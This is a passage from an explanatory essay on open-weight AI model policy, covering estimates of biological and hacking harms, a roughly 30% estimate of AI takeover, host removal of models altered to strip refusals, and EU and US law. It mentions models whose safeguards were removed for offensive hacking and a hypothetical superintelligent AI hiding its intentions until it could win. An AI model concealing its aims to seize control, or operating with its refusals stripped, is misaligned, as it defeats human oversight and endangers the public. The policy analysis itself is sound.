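Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the deaths, because of the much larger danger that powerful AI systems will take control from humans, which Greenblatt considers roughly 30% likely. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how models work and may make the public more aware of what AI can do, and Greenblatt expects both to lower that risk.

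Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, so the argument only requires open release to reduce that expected toll by about one part in 16,000, which would save 100,000 lives. If the expected toll is a thousand times smaller, release would have to reduce it by about one sixteenth to save as many lives, which seems far too much to expect from publishing one model.

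A reader of the essay questioned even the small reduction, saying safety researchers seemed to have hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could keep the largest models closed without much loss to research. Greenblatt agreed the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. Greenblatt also said the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

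Greenblatt thinks open release would probably begin to do more harm than good once a model could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy itself and survive without human help. Greenblatt is less certain about models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks the same is probably true of them. Greenblatt does not campaign for open release even of less capable models, and calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

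The estimate applies only if models give amateurs significant help. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 already did. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle the question.

Greenblatt also recommends measures that do not depend on settling these arguments. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders and customers more carefully, which Greenblatt thinks could remove most of the risk from amateurs. Screening works equally well whether someone uses an uncensored model or a textbook, and it withholds no information. It would not address hacking, and Greenblatt expects it to be less effective once models can help design new weapons.

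### Alexander's argument for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against an immediate ban on open weights in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of open ones, so if closed models became dangerous, people would have about that long to prepare before an open model could be as dangerous.

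Alexander thinks governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so campaigners should demand action in advance only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. A superintelligent AI that hid its intentions until it could win would justify demanding action in advance, but criminals using open models for hacking would not, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

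Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most past attempts by individuals and groups killed nobody, and a model would probably double an attacker's effectiveness before increasing it a thousandfold. An attack that killed two people would then alarm governments before a large one became possible. Alexander admits that such attacks are rare and AI advances quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning first.

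Alexander also sees a benefit in open weights because they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. The month before, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities.

A ban after the first disaster would not recall the model that caused it. Alexander's argument can still hold if danger grows gradually, because the ban would stop the release of later, far more dangerous models, but it fails if one release is enough for a catastrophe. The argument is therefore more convincing for hacking, where defenders can repair software between attacks, than for a contagious virus.

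The warning may also be shorter than Alexander assumes. By December the best open model was only about three months behind in general ability, though the lag in hacking seems to be longer. Governments might also miss the warning, because if an attacker used a model at home and investigators never found out, they might not connect the attack with open weights. Alexander's approach would work better if closed developers published what their newest models could do.

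### What a host can remove

Websites that distribute models can act faster than governments. Hugging Face's policy restricts content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The policy also lets the company restrict models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that this part does not set out the criteria or specify whether the company must notify the uploader.

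Hugging Face's policy does not ban a model just because someone has removed its refusals. Stokel-Walker reported that in early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. The same person's account still offered another altered version, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different account offered a version described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

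The company may have had a reason it did not give. But judging from the public facts, the removed model differed from some of the remaining ones more in how it was advertised than in what it could do. A rule based on advertising is easy to enforce and may discourage people from promoting models for crime, but people can easily evade it by choosing a less provocative name. GLM-5.3 can write exploits without any alteration, so removing every uncensored copy would leave the original available.

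Removal also does little about copies on other accounts and websites. Civitai, another site for sharing AI models, announced in 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which might help hosts recognise a banned model under a new name. This would have little effect unless hosts shared their results with each other.

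A stricter rule against everything labelled "uncensored" would remove more of the dangerous models, but it would also catch models altered to discuss Chinese history or summarise criminal cases. A host could be more precise by testing the most downloaded altered models with requests for weapons and malware, and restricting those that give substantial help. Since a few accounts supply most downloads, this could cover much of the demand without testing thousands of models. An altered model that answered political questions but still refused to help with a nerve agent could remain available.

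Andrew Arditi, who told Stokel-Walker he was torn about altered models, wants something between full control by developers and the removal of almost every limit. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that Arditi favours research into customising models without removing all their safeguards. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards do not justify the risks. Arditi's proposal would meet many of the needs that defenders of uncensored models describe, but someone who downloads the weights can still alter the model further than the customisation allows.

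### What the law says about altered models

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from some of its documentation requirements. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a set amount of computing power.

A voluntary code published in July 2025 helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises them to take core safety measures before releasing any model, open or closed. Because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

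People who alter a model usually have few duties under the EU's AI Act. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat them as the developer of a new model only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A person who removes refusals at home and a company that retrains a model on 40,000 political answers would both fall far below that threshold. Other laws still apply if someone uses the model to commit a crime.

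In the United States, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models in July 2025. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, according to the news site Transformer, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

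Approval before release would suit open weights better than penalties afterwards, because the developer can still withhold the weights. Regulators would need to test an altered version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they tested only the original, a model with good refusals could pass even though anyone could remove them after release. An American regulator would also find it hard to stop Chinese companies, which make the most capable open models, from publishing weights.

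Licences are a weaker form of control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A developer can sue a company that openly breaks a licence but may never learn about someone who breaks one at home.

None of these measures legally distinguishes removing safety tuning from removing political tuning. The European threshold depends on the computing power used to alter a model, so it would apply equally to R1 1776 and a model altered to write ransomware if both alterations used the same amount. China's rules include subversion and terrorism in one list of risks, and a public service there could break the rules by removing either kind of tuning. The White House budget office comes closer to making the distinction, since it lets American agencies ask whether a vendor changed a model to satisfy another government's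 rules. But that question concerns adding political tuning, and it applies only to what the government buys.

Lawmakers could judge an altered model by what it does instead of whether someone altered it. The largest Qwen model that García-Ferrero and colleagues altered kept its safety refusals when it lost most of its political ones, but a smaller model lost many of both. A rule based on whether a model gives dangerous help could allow the first and restrict the second, without requiring a government to decide which political answers were correct.
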